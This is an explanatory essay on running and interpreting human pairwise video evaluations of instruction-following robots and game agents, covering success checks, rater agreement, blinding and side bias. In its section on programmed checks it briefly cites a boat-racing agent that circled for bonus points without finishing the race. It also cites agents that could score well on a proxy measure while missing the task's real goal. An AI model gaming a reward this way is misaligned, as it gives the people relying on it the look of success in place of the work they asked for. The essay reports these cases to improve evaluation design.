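# Human pairwise evaluation of instruction-following embodied agents, and how to read rater agreement

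## What is a paired-video evaluation, and why use one?

A paired-video evaluation compares how well two artificial agents follow instructions. People watch recordings of both agents attempting the same instruction and vote for the better attempt. The agents are embodied, meaning that they perceive and act in a simulated or physical world, for instance by steering a video game character or moving a robot arm. Robotics papers call the trained controller of such an agent a policy. Once there are enough votes on enough instructions, a statistical model turns them into a ranking.

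Suppose two robot arms each receive the written instruction "put the carrot on the plate". The first arm is slow and pauses after gripping the carrot, but sets it down on the plate. The second moves quickly and smoothly but lets go too early, and the carrot hits the rim and rolls onto the table. Each recorded attempt is a rollout. Two rollouts by different agents form a video pair if they have the same instruction and matching starting conditions, which here means that the carrot and the plate start in the same places. A person called a rater watches the pair and votes on which arm did better. In some studies raters must pick a winner (a forced choice), while in others they can call a tie.

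The two arms are invented, but the task is common. *ViPRA* (2025), a paper on robot control, describes the version in SIMPLER, a suite of simulated tests for robot arms. In that version, the carrot and the plate sit on two corners of a 15-centimetre square on a tabletop. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three policies nearly the same instruction, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Two policies succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both because it never grasped the carrot.

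Robot manipulation is now a main use of the method. Jangir and colleagues collected 8,749 votes from crowdworkers on videos of six policies. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared policies on physical arms, although they ran the robots themselves and judged the attempts live. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses an AI model to make the comparison, which saves labour, but still treats human comparison as the natural reference. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed scoring entries in a Minecraft contest by votes on pairs of videos. Evaluations in other game worlds sometimes use recordings without pairing them. In DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, for example, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

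Paired comparison is far older than any of these systems. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to convert the share of judges who prefer one item to another into a distance between the two on a scale. Paired comparison already existed, but according to *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* it had "no quantitative logic" until then. In an early application, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone asked 266 Chicago students to pick the more serious offence in each of 171 pairs, guessing if they had to.

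### Where programmed checks fall short

Human judges are useful even in simulation, where the carrot's exact position is always known, because it is difficult to turn the words of an instruction into numbers. Most simulated benchmarks rely on a success check, a short program that reads the state of the scene and returns success or failure. The programmer has to decide which measurements count as success. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of a "lift" task, in which someone must decide exactly how high counts as lifted and how far that height should change with the object. For the carrot, someone must decide how close to the centre of the plate is close enough, and whether a carrot leaning on the rim is on the plate.

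Success depends on time limits as well as distances. *H-VLA* (2026) compares two set-ups of the simulated carrot task, one with a limit of 60 steps and the other with a limit of 1,200. The slow arm could fail under the shorter limit and pass under the longer one with the same movements. The longer set-up also ends the attempt as soon as the arm succeeds, so the arm can't be penalised for knocking something over afterwards.

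In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checks for 142 tasks in three benchmarks of simulated manipulation. Benchmark designers usually test a check by running a scripted expert and confirming that it passes. This doesn't show how the check handles a learned policy, which may stop halfway or finish the job by another route. The team therefore had a language model read each instruction and the code of its check, and propose situations in which the check's verdict would not match the instruction. The model then built these situations in the simulator and ran the original check on them, and a separate model inspected the rendered images.

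Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict. After the images were reviewed and duplicates were removed, 61 distinct defects remained across 49 tasks. In 40 of them, the check passed an unfinished attempt. One check counts a bottle as shaken once the robot has lifted it three centimetres. Another counts a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still holds it 21 centimetres above, because the program reads the command to open the gripper and ignores the actual position of the fingers. In the other 21, the check failed a finished attempt. For example, a robot told to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, fails unless it also brings them to the centre of the table, which isn't part of the instruction.

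The 61 faults came from a deliberate search, so their number is not a measure of how much they distort ordinary results. When Song and colleagues repaired the checks and scored the same rollouts again, the verdict changed for up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts. False passes and false failures can partly cancel out, but an error of that size could still reverse the order of two policies that are a few points apart.

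Defects of this kind can be fixed, and a careful programmer with a generous time limit could probably write a correct check for the carrot. Other instructions have no agreed formula for success. One of the Minecraft tasks that Shah and colleagues set is to build a house in the same style as the other houses in a village, without damaging the village. People can usually see whether a new house fits in. A programmer could count matching blocks or measure the slope of the roof, but an agent might then score well with a house that does not fit in. Shah and colleagues cite a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect bonus points without ever finishing the race.

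Some evidence also suggests that programmed checks become less useful as agents improve. In the Playhouse, a simulated house where one player gives instructions and another carries them out, the DeepMind team compared agents' scores on scripted tasks with the judgements of people who interacted with the agents live. The scores matched the judgements poorly, particularly once agents passed a certain level of competence. The agents date from 2022 and there were few scripted tasks, so the finding may not apply to every benchmark.

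### What a comparison adds and what it gives up

Even a success check that makes no errors loses information when it gives both agents the same verdict. *HyperSim* (2026), a paper on transferring robot skills from simulation to the real world, argues that a plain success rate treats all failures alike, even though an arm that fails after reaching the right position has shown more ability than one that never gets there. In *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025), three policies had a success rate of zero at lifting a tray but completed 35% to 48% of the task's stages. Two other policies had similar success rates at packing a box (54% and 48%), but the less successful one moved with a quarter of the jerk, a measure of abrupt motion, and took much shorter paths.

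Wang and colleagues recover these differences with further programmed measures. *ViPRA* does something similar on a small scale by counting successful grasps separately from full successes, which would give the quick arm credit for picking up the carrot. But researchers have to choose every such measure in advance. In a comparison, the rater decides what to consider, and can take account of a near miss, a clumsy recovery or a damaged object even if nobody thought to program a measure for it.

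In a study by Atreya and colleagues, evaluators gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100 and also said which of the two attempts they preferred. In one comparison, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver as instructed, and the evaluator preferred the one that at least brought the cloth near the other objects. In another, both policies completed the task, but one succeeded on the first try while the other dropped a computer mouse and had to pick it up again. The preference and the progress scores diverged in 11% of comparisons, either because the evaluator preferred one of two attempts with equal scores or because they preferred the attempt with the lower score. Progress scores would have given the same result in most cases, and Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of ranking.

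The gain is largest when every attempt succeeds. A blinded study in *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) used only clips in which the robot completed its task, so the success rate was 100% on both sides. Raters still favoured the same method in about 70% of comparisons, or 80% excluding ties. The study compared two ways of producing demonstrations for robots to learn from, not two policies. Raters were told to consider stability and safety as well as whether the movements were reasonable. Even so, the result shows that people can see consistent differences between attempts that a success check would treat as identical.

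However, a vote records only which attempt is better, not whether either is good. If both arms drop the carrot, the one that drops it nearer the plate will probably win. An arm could therefore lead the ranking without ever putting a carrot on a plate. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent is fit for use also needs a success mark or a progress score. Voting also takes people's time, so a programmed check is preferable wherever a sound one exists.

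### Reliability, validity and certainty about the ranking

Reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same answer about the same material. If ten raters watch the carrot pair and nine vote for the slow arm, reliability on that pair is high, whereas a five-to-five split would make it low. Careful raters can still split. Thurstone observed that even a single observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and raters may also interpret the question differently. "Which arm did better?" can refer to the result or to the quality of the movement, and in the carrot pair one arm got the better result while the other moved better.

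Validity is how far the answers measure what the study is meant to measure. If the question is which arm carried out the instruction, the slow arm should win, since its carrot is on the plate. Suppose nine of the ten raters vote for the quick arm because it looks more capable. They agree as much as before, but they are wrong. Thurstone allowed that the group's judgement in his study of offences "may be quite wrong" by objective standards. This did not trouble him, because he was measuring how serious the offences seemed to his students. Shah and colleagues similarly accept that raters in their contest may give too much weight to features that matter little, because entrants are supposed to build agents that raters will judge well. The problem is harder to set aside when a study measures whether agents follow instructions.

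Which answers count as valid depends on what the study is trying to measure. Jangir and colleagues describe a policy that did little more than lower its arm slowly onto the workbench and succeeded because the target object happened to be in the way. Its automatic score was higher than those of policies that had searched more actively but failed. The score was accurate about the outcome but misleading about skill, and a human rater with no guidance could reasonably have voted either way.

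Certainty about the ranking is how sure we can be that the agents would keep the same order in a fresh set of rollouts and votes, which is different from how well raters agree. Suppose raters watch ten video pairs, agree unanimously on every one, and prefer the slow arm in six. Reliability is perfect, but a fair coin lands heads six or more times in ten tosses about 38% of the time, so the evidence that the slow arm is better in general is weak. Conversely, the ranking can be well established even when agreement is low. If every rater has a 55% chance of voting for the slow arm on any pair, two raters will agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), barely more than by chance. Yet 10,000 independent votes of this kind would estimate the slow arm's share to within about one percentage point, enough to put its lead beyond reasonable doubt.

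Collecting more votes does not make an evaluation more valid. Jangir and colleagues give a confidence interval for each policy's strength, which is a range of values compatible with the votes. Those intervals would be no wider if the raters had been rewarding smooth movement instead of following instructions.

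## How is a comparison run, from instruction to vote?

In most paired-video evaluations, researchers choose instructions, match the starting conditions, record rollouts and decide which to pair. Raters then watch the pairs and vote, often adding a written reason. Careless mistakes in the early steps are hard to fix later because raters can only judge the videos they see.

The 2022 round of BASALT, the Minecraft contest that includes the village-house task, is well documented. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released the votes from that round as a dataset. Sixty-five crowdworkers spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons of 17 players: the entries of 13 teams, a baseline that imitated human play, an agent that acted at random, and two of the researchers. For the more recent RobotArena ∞, Jangir and colleagues ran six robot policies in 70 simulated scenes that software had built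 from videos of real robots.

### Choosing the instructions

BASALT had four tasks: find a cave; build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; build an animal pen in a village and lure in at least two animals of one kind; and build a house that matches its neighbours. The choice of tasks can decide the winner. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the scores from the contest's first round, which had the same four tasks. An average entry would score zero. The winning team scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, where no other team exceeded 0.21, and averaged just below zero on the other three. Without the waterfall task, it would have finished fourth.

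Robot policies' scores depend on the choice of scenes in much the same way. Jangir and colleagues found that X-VLA was among the best two of the six policies on scenes built from one collection of robot recordings. On scenes from another collection, its automatic score was zero, while RoboVLM, which had done worse than X-VLA on the first, scored 19%. Policies also did much better on the four scenes of the SIMPLER suite than on 70 scenes built from the same recordings. Jangir and colleagues suspect that SIMPLER overstates performance because it has few scenes and their selection is biased.

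Researchers who built one of the agents may unintentionally favour instructions that suit it. They can guard against this by drawing the instructions at random from a larger pool before looking at any results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in their Video2World study, reported in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*. They drew 54 cases at random from a pool of 195, making sure that every type of task appeared at least once. Unlike in the other studies, raters compared simulated reconstructions of a video. AI coding agents watched a video of a robot or a person handling objects, then wrote a program that rebuilt the scene in simulation and made a simulated robot repeat the task. Raters saw the original video beside two of these reconstructions and chose the more faithful one.

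Both agents also need the instruction in a form they can use. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Minecraft agents on 30 tasks. Its own agent takes its instruction as a video clip of someone doing the task, while another, STEVE-1, takes either text or a shorter clip. The clips for these two agents came from the same set of recordings, which made that comparison fairer. Three versions of an older model, VPT, take no instruction, so they had no way of knowing the task. One looks for trees wherever it starts, because its developers trained it to find diamonds, and the first step is collecting wood. Low ranks for the VPT versions were therefore to be expected and are a poor measure of how well they play.

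### Matching the starting conditions

Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and players with the same seed start in the same surroundings. Milani and colleagues paired only videos from the same seed. Otherwise, an agent that started beside a cave could have beaten a better explorer that started far from one.

Some seeds make the task impossible for both players. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, their account of the contest, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) mention that the game sometimes starts players in a snowy region with no animals to pen. The organisers therefore promised to use seeds with suitable animals nearby. On an impossible task, voters could only have compared how the agents failed.

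In simulation, researchers can match the start by loading the same scene twice. On a physical table, someone has to put the carrot and the plate back before every attempt, and a careless reset could favour one side of the comparison. Policies can be sensitive to such details. When Jangir and colleagues changed the background of their simulated scenes or moved the objects around, every policy they tested did worse.

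Even with a perfect match, a particular scene may happen to suit one agent. Repeating the task from several starts reduces this risk, and the 2022 contest had ten seeds per task.

### Recording rollouts and choosing which to show

The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the choice of clips can strongly affect the result. In the introductory track of the 2022 contest, agents worked towards a diamond shovel and were scored on their best result in 20 attempts. One of the models available to entrants obtained diamonds in 20% of its attempts. An agent with that success rate has a 99% chance of finding diamonds at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.8²⁰), so its best clip would nearly always look as good as one from an agent that found diamonds every time. Milani and colleagues chose this rule because the track was meant to introduce newcomers to the software, and they did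 not use it for the main ranking. Researchers who show raters only each agent's best clip are using the same rule for a ranking, where it can hide large differences in reliability.

A single rollout can mislead even if nobody cherry-picks it. Suppose the slow arm puts the carrot on the plate in 60% of its attempts and the quick arm in 40%. If researchers record one attempt by each, there is a 16% chance that only the quick arm succeeds (0.4 × 0.4). A hundred raters could watch that pair of videos and all correctly vote for the quick arm, even though the slow arm succeeds more often overall.

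Cai and colleagues reduced this risk by recording ten videos of each agent on each task. For every vote, they drew a task and two agents at random, and then one of the ten videos for each agent. A lucky rollout therefore had only a one-in-ten chance of representing its agent in any match on that task. The drawback is that the two videos were drawn separately, so they could show different worlds. They specified the type of landscape and the agent's equipment for each task, but this is a looser match than a shared seed. Researchers can keep the random draw and also match the worlds by drawing a seed at random and showing both agents' attempts from it.

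Missing recordings can also introduce selection bias. Tang and colleagues planned 135 comparisons but had complete, verified material for only 83. They left out the other 52 and did not replace them with better-looking examples. If a video was missing because a coding agent's program had failed to run, raters saw an anonymous failure panel in its place, so the agent was still judged on the failure. If it was missing because of a technical fault, the team set the comparison aside and did not count it as a loss. This was fair to the agents, but it left coverage uneven. Only 13 of the 27 planned comparisons with a human-assisted reconstruction went ahead.

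### Deciding which agents to pair

Drawing match-ups at random, as *GROOT* does, is simple but can waste votes. The 17 players in the 2022 contest form 136 possible match-ups on each task, and some have an obvious winner, such as a human expert against an agent that acts at random. The organisers spent $14,849 on the evaluation, or nearly $5 per valid vote, so they had good reason to avoid match-ups like that.

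The contest used adaptive pairing, which means choosing each new match-up based on earlier votes. It relied on TrueSkill, a rating system from video gaming that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. When a worker opened the page, software picked one of the four tasks at random, then chose two videos to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. This kind of rule favours agents that have had few votes. Other things being equal, it also favours pairing agents of similar skill, which has a side effect on rater agreement.

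Let *p* be the chance that a rater votes for the slow arm over the quick one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning votes into a ranking, the information that one vote adds about the gap between two agents is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. If two raters vote independently, each with the same chance *p*, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9, and only 2% when it is 0.99. The match-ups that are most useful for ranking are therefore also the ones on which raters are most likely to disagree.

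This calculation treats every video pair from the same two agents as equally hard to judge, which is too simple. If two evenly matched arms each succeed in half of their attempts, one will succeed and the other fail in about half of the video pairs, and raters may well agree about those. Disagreement is more likely in the other half, where both arms succeed or both fail and raters have to weigh finer points. If one arm succeeds 95% of the time and the other 5%, only about one pair in ten is of this harder kind, so disagreement is less likely overall.

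Low agreement in a study that pairs agents adaptively is weak evidence that the raters were careless, because the software may have chosen pairs that were hard to judge. Comparing the figure with one from a study that paired agents at random would also be misleading.

### Showing the videos and collecting the vote

Raters in the 2022 contest saw two videos side by side with the instruction the players had received, and could look at examples of good attempts. They answered several questions about the task before saying which player was better overall. In the waterfall task, they marked whether each player had made a waterfall and ended the video facing it. They also judged which player had moved more efficiently, chosen the better location, taken the better picture and seemed more human. The dataset holds 27,905 such judgements, including the overall votes.

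Separate questions help explain an overall preference. The agent from the winning team, GoUp, came closer to the human players in how often it made waterfalls, but did much worse than they did on location and picture. Milani and colleagues also suggest using the random agent to check the raters. It should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, so high marks elsewhere would suggest that raters were careless or had misunderstood the question. A possible disadvantage is that the specific questions come first and may influence what raters consider when answering the overall one.

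Cai and colleagues guided their raters more openly, with a scale of achievement for each task. For building a snow golem, a figure made of two snow blocks and a carved pumpkin, the scale goes from placing no blocks, to placing one kind, to placing both kinds, to completing the golem. The scale should make votes more consistent, but it also makes them more like a programmed check, because raters have less room to consider anything the scale leaves out. It also doesn't distinguish between two attempts that reach the same point.

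None of this helps if raters don't watch the videos. The house task allowed players up to twelve minutes, but raters spent an average of just over six minutes on each pair. Unless most agents stopped early, many raters must have skipped through the videos or sped them up. Tang and colleagues accepted a preference only after at least 90% of each video had played, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove raters were paying attention. They also showed each recording in full and at its original speed, including the waiting at the end. Trimming can change a result, because if a clip stopped as the quick arm let go, raters wouldn't see the carrot roll off the plate.

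Asking raters for a written reason gives researchers another way to detect inattention. The 2022 contest required at least 100 characters. The organisers read these explanations and discarded 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. Milani and colleagues found that this helped substantially and recommend it for future contests, in addition to screening raters beforehand.

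Jangir and colleagues had raters describe each robot's actions before voting, and report that written explanations made the votes more accurate. The order probably matters, because a rater who must describe both attempts first has to look at both, while a reason written after the vote may only defend a hasty choice.

Written reasons can also show why a rater preferred one player to the other. In the waterfall task, one rater chose a player who had not finished because it could at least find its way around, while the other player couldn't climb the mountain. The ranking gives that vote the same weight as a vote for a beautiful waterfall.

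### What answers should raters be able to give?

With a forced choice, as in *GROOT*, every vote favours one agent, and even raters with only a slight preference have to state it. But raters with no preference have to guess, and nobody can later tell their guesses from real judgements. Random guesses make the two agents look more evenly matched and make raters seem to disagree more. Guesses that follow a habit, such as picking the smoother movement when in doubt, can shift the ranking.

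A tie option avoids this, but a large share of the votes can then be ties. In the first BASALT contest, 80% of answers were draws. In 2022 the share ranged from 28% for finding a cave to 44% for the animal pen. The organisers collected extra votes on the pen and the house, where draws were most common, to get steadier results. They welcomed the overall fall in draws, but noted that it may be partly due to the move from a small group of contractors to crowdworkers.

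A tie can also be ambiguous. In the waterfall task, raters were supposed to answer "draw" to the question about the better picture if neither player had photographed a waterfall. A "draw" could therefore mean either that the two pictures were equally good or that there were no waterfall pictures to compare. This is the most important distinction for judging whether agents follow instructions.

Tang and colleagues separated the two by offering five answers. A and B referred only to the positions of the two reconstructions on the screen, so the first two rows of the table don't show which system did better.

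| Answer | Votes | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 79 | 32% |
| B is better | 82 | 33% |
| Equivalent | 14 | 6% |
| Both poor | 68 | 27% |
| Unable to judge, or playback problem | 6 | 2% |

With a forced choice, all 249 votes would have gone to A or B, including the 88 (more than a third) from raters who chose neither. With a single tie option, there would have been 82 ties, and a reader might have concluded that the systems were often equally good, when 68 of those ties meant "both poor". These proportions come from reconstructed scenes and may not hold for robot policies or game-playing agents, but the same confusion can arise wherever both attempts often fail.

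"Unable to judge" is meant for cases in which the rater lacks the evidence to decide, for example because a video won't play or the camera angle hides the carrot. In Video2World, however, all six of these answers came from two comparisons in which both programs had failed to run, so raters saw only failure panels. "Both poor" would also have been a reasonable answer. Tang and colleagues excluded the six votes from their ranking, so two double failures dropped out of it. Raters need to know in advance which answer to give when both programs fail to run.

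One reason to prefer the longer list is that researchers can merge detailed answers later, but can't split a tie into its two meanings. However, a rater who chooses "both poor" doesn't say which attempt was less poor, and may well have had a view. Researchers can solve this by asking both whether each attempt succeeded and which was better. The waterfall form came close to this, since raters marked whether each player had made a waterfall and then gave an overall preference.

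### How many raters see the same pair?

To measure agreement, researchers need at least two votes on the same two videos. Many studies are not set up to provide them.

| Study | Votes | Answers | Raters per video pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, BASALT 2021 | Thousands | Either player, or draw | One per match |
| Milani and colleagues, BASALT 2022 | 3,049 | Either player, or draw | No set number |
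| Cai and colleagues, *GROOT* | 1,500 | Forced choice | One per match |
| Jangir and colleagues, RobotArena ∞ | 8,749 | Either policy, or tie | Not reported; each rater saw a random subset |
| Tang and colleagues, Video2World | 249 | Five answers | Three |

In the 2022 contest, 136 match-ups, four tasks and ten seeds make 5,440 possible video pairs, assuming one video per player and seed. The 3,049 votes could not have covered them all. Some pairs may have come up more than once because the pairing was adaptive, but the design did not ensure repeats. *GROOT* had ten videos per agent and task, which made tens of thousands of possible pairs for 1,500 votes, and any repeats would have been accidental.

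RobotArena ∞ is harder to classify. Six policies form 15 match-ups, so 70 scenes give 1,050 combinations of match-up and scene, averaging about eight votes each. Unless the team recorded many rollouts of every policy in every scene, different raters must often have watched the same videos. If so, someone with the individual votes could calculate their agreement.

Only Tang and colleagues planned for raters to overlap, with three different raters judging each comparison. Excluding the two double failures, all three agreed on 31 of the remaining 81 comparisons (38%), counting "equivalent" and "both poor" as the same answer. Three people answering at random in the same proportions would all agree about 11% of the time. Each of the 12 raters also saw one earlier comparison again without warning, and eight gave the same answer as before. Twelve repeats are too few for a precise estimate, but they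 suggest that raters disagree partly because individuals are unsure of their own judgement.

If three people judge every pair, the same number of votes covers only a third as many pairs, and new rollouts usually improve a ranking more than extra votes on old ones. A sensible compromise is to have several raters judge a random subset of the pairs. With 3,000 votes, researchers could have three raters judge each of 200 pairs and still have 2,400 votes for pairs judged by one person. The subset has to be random because agreement on only the clearest or hardest pairs would not represent agreement on the rest.

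## What do blinding and random placement protect against?

A vote can favour an agent for reasons unrelated to what it did in the video. The rater may admire the laboratory that built it, prefer whatever is on the left, or click without watching. Researchers can prevent some of these problems when they design the study and check for some of them in the votes afterwards.

### Hiding which agent is which

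Raters who know that the quick arm is a famous laboratory's newest model may expect it to win and excuse the dropped carrot as bad luck. Blinding removes this expectation by hiding which agent made which video. Names can leak through captions or file names, so Lan, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave every image a meaningless 16-character code in *EZCAM*, a study of agents that move a camera through a virtual scene to find a good photograph. Even an anonymous label can create expectations if it never changes, because people who have seen "Policy B" fail three times will expect it to fail again. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for robots, describes a protocol that reshuffles the labels for every new arrangement of objects.

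Several papers describe their evaluations as "double-blind", which in medicine usually means that neither the patients nor the people treating them know who is getting which treatment. The term has no settled meaning in comparisons of agents, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether the person running the agents was blinded. Jangir and colleagues use it for videos recorded in simulation, where software ran the policies and there was no robot operator to blind. Atreya and colleagues use it for tests on physical arms in which the same evaluator runs and judges the two policies, seeing only the internet addresses of the servers that host them. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) uses it for a procedure meant to separate running the robot from assessing the result. Software picks the next policy under an alias, and the operator carries out the attempt without knowing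 which policy it is.

This matters a great deal on a physical robot because the operator can affect an attempt before anyone judges it. The operator has to put the carrot back and decide when to stop a robot that is making no progress. An operator who hopes the slow arm will win may unintentionally place its carrot slightly closer to the gripper. Raters who watch the recordings later can't correct for this, even if they are fully blinded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing robot policies, points out that people who gather demonstrations for a robot learn how to set up a scene for maximum success, and recommends that other people run the evaluation.

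In the study by Atreya and colleagues, blinding also protects the choice of task. The evaluator arranges the scene and writes the instruction after the server has assigned the two policies, so an evaluator who knew their names could choose a task that suited a favourite. But teams are expected to host their own policies, and they can earn comparisons for those policies by evaluating other people's, so an evaluator might recognise the address of their own team's server. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied how evaluators who vote at random or deliberately mislead would affect the ranking.

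### Interleaving trials to spread out drift

Laboratory conditions change as motors warm up, parts wear and the light shifts. If researchers record all of the slow arm's attempts on Monday and all of the quick arm's on Friday, any change during the week will look like a difference between the arms. *Mulligan* cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of 8 from identical starting conditions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Blinding the raters would not have helped, because they would have seen real failures and voted accordingly.

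The usual remedy is to interleave the trials by running every agent from one starting arrangement before moving on to the next. Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *The Gaussian Is Enough*, did this in 1,250 attempts at two-armed tasks, comparing versions of robot policies that differed in one technical choice. They ran the versions in a new random order for each arrangement, so changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention affected all of them about equally. In a fixed order, one agent would always get the cooler motors and the fresher operator. *Being-H0.7* (2026) also describes a randomised order, with 20 blind trials per method on each task.

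Researchers can easily lose interleaving when they add an agent late. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) interleaved three robot policies in its original blinded sessions, then tested two more later on the same layouts, restored from photographs. All five ran together on only three additional layouts. Photographs can restore object positions, but not the condition of the robot or the room on the original day. Comparisons between the early and late policies are therefore more exposed to drift than comparisons among the first three.

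Raters' attention also drifts. Showing both videos together gives some protection because a tired rater is tired for both, so fatigue mostly adds careless votes without favouring either agent. Breaks can reduce careless votes. In a comparison of AI video generators, *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) prompted raters to rest after every 50 pairs.

### Random placement and the test for side bias

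Suppose one vote in ten goes to the left-hand video whatever it shows, and the other votes split evenly between the two arms. If the slow arm is always on the left, it will win 55% of the votes. If a computer picks the sides at random, each arm will be on the left about half the time and will win close to 50% of the votes.

Random placement stops side bias from favouring either agent, but 10% of votes still go to the left regardless of performance. If careful raters would give the slow arm 70% of their votes, it will receive 68% (0.9 × 70%, plus half of that 10%). Side bias therefore makes agents look more alike than they are. It also raises agreement between two raters who both favour the left if they see the same layout, and lowers it if they see opposite layouts.

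Researchers can test for side bias after the fact only if they recorded where each agent appeared in every vote. They can then compare an agent's win rate on the left with its win rate on the right. Lan and colleagues did this with 106 participants, who each judged the same 15 pairs of photographs, for a total of 1,590 forced choices. Each pair contained a photograph by the EZCAM agent and the best one by any competing method in the same scene, and software randomly assigned the sides for every choice.

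| Position of EZCAM's photograph | Choices | Won by EZCAM | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 789 | 742 | 94.04% |
| Right | 801 | 749 | 93.51% |

The difference is about half a percentage point. If we treat the choices as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −2 to +3 points, so the photograph's position can have had only a small effect on EZCAM's win rate.

Participants clicked left 794 times and right 796 times, but click totals are a weaker test because they also depend on where the better photograph was. For one pair, EZCAM's photograph was on the left for 63 of the 106 participants, and 62 participants clicked left. Those clicks alone might look like a preference for the left, but most participants were choosing EZCAM's photograph.

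This result is weak evidence about closer contests. Suppose raters choose the left 70% of the time when they can't decide. If they are undecided on 4% of choices, an agent's win rate will be 1.6 percentage points higher on the left than on the right, which the EZCAM test could easily miss. If they are undecided on half of the choices, the gap will be 20 points. EZCAM won so clearly that few participants can have been undecided. They were also comparing still photographs, which is quicker than comparing two videos playing at once. A study of evenly matched robot arms needs its own test for side bias, preferably with a separate result for the closest match-ups.

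### Making sure that raters watch

Locking the vote buttons is the simplest protection against hasty votes. Inbasekar and colleagues kept them locked until ten seconds after both videos had loaded and started playing together. The simultaneous start also kept raters from forming an opinion of whichever video loaded first. The clips lasted about five to eight seconds, so ten seconds was enough to see each in full. The same timer would be almost useless for a twelve-minute Minecraft recording, where requiring raters to play a set share of the video makes more sense.

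A timer can't detect whether anyone is looking at the screen, so many studies also include test pairs whose right answer is already known. Jangir and colleagues used the first ten video pairs as a quiz. They chose pairs with clear differences in performance, and only people who got at least eight right could continue. If none of the correct answers is a tie, someone who guesses between the two videos each time has a 5.5% chance of passing (56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers). Someone who picks at random among the two videos and "tie" has about a 0.3% chance.

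A longer quiz is harder to pass by luck. *WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI models that generate interactive video worlds, required raters to score at least 80% on 20 practice pairs. Someone guessing between two answers would pass about 0.6% of the time. Because a quiz at the start can't measure attention later on, *WBENCH* also hid test pairs among the real ones, at a rate of 5%, and flagged anyone who scored below 85% on them.

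That threshold may be stricter than it looks. The study had 400 raters and 13,515 comparisons, each judged by three people. If the work was evenly spread, each rater judged about 100 pairs and saw about five hidden tests. One mistake in five tests gives a score of 80%, which is below the threshold. A careful rater who gets 95% of clear pairs right would make at least one mistake about 23% of the time. With so few tests, a flag is a good reason to check a rater's other answers but not enough to justify deleting them.

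Written reasons, unlike test pairs, give researchers evidence on every vote. The 417 answers that Milani and colleagues discarded from the 2022 BASALT contest came from workers who had more than 10,000 approved jobs, an approval rate above 99%, and had completed a questionnaire on basic Minecraft knowledge. Selecting workers with good records is evidently not enough to prevent bad answers. Written reasons have probably become less useful since then, because a rater can now ask a language model for a plausible explanation. Reasons that mention specific events in the video are more convincing because researchers can check them against the recording.

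### What screening misses, and how it can inflate agreement

Easy test pairs are good for catching raters who aren't watching, because nearly anyone who watches will get them right. For the same reason, they can't show how well someone judges a close pair. In a separate study by Lan and colleagues, 37 people compared 60 pairs of images that an automatic system had scored for beauty. Raters who expressed a preference chose the higher-scoring image 97% of the time when the scores were far apart, but only 57% of the time when they were closest. More than half of the answers on the closest pairs were "similar" or "cannot judge". The automatic score may itself be wrong about close pairs, so 57% isn't a measure of the raters' accuracy. But nearly everyone would have passed a test made only of the pairs with the widest gaps, and their results wouldn't have shown how they would judge the closest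 pairs.

Easy pairs can also let through raters who use the wrong criterion. If the better robot in every test pair both finishes the task and moves smoothly, someone who cares only about smooth movement will choose correctly every time. The carrot pair would be a better test of whether raters follow the instruction, since the arm that moves better drops the carrot. Researchers who use such a pair must first tell raters that the result matters more than the movement. The votes will then reflect that rule, which is appropriate if the study is meant to measure instruction following.

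Removing raters because they disagree with the others can raise agreement without making the votes more reliable. If three raters toss a coin for every pair, any two of them will agree about half of the time. If the researchers then discard the minority vote whenever the raters split two to one, the remaining votes will agree 100% of the time, although every vote was random. Removing a whole rater for frequent dissent has a weaker effect in the same direction. It can also make the result less valid. If nine of ten raters prefer the quick arm because it looks capable, the researchers will remove the one rater who noticed where the carrot landed.

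Disagreeing with other raters is not good evidence of carelessness, either. One rater in the study by Inbasekar and colleagues judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer on 89.7% of them, while different raters agreed only 66.9% of the time on average. This rater was a co-author and may have been unusually consistent, but the gap suggests that people can disagree because they have different, fairly stable preferences.

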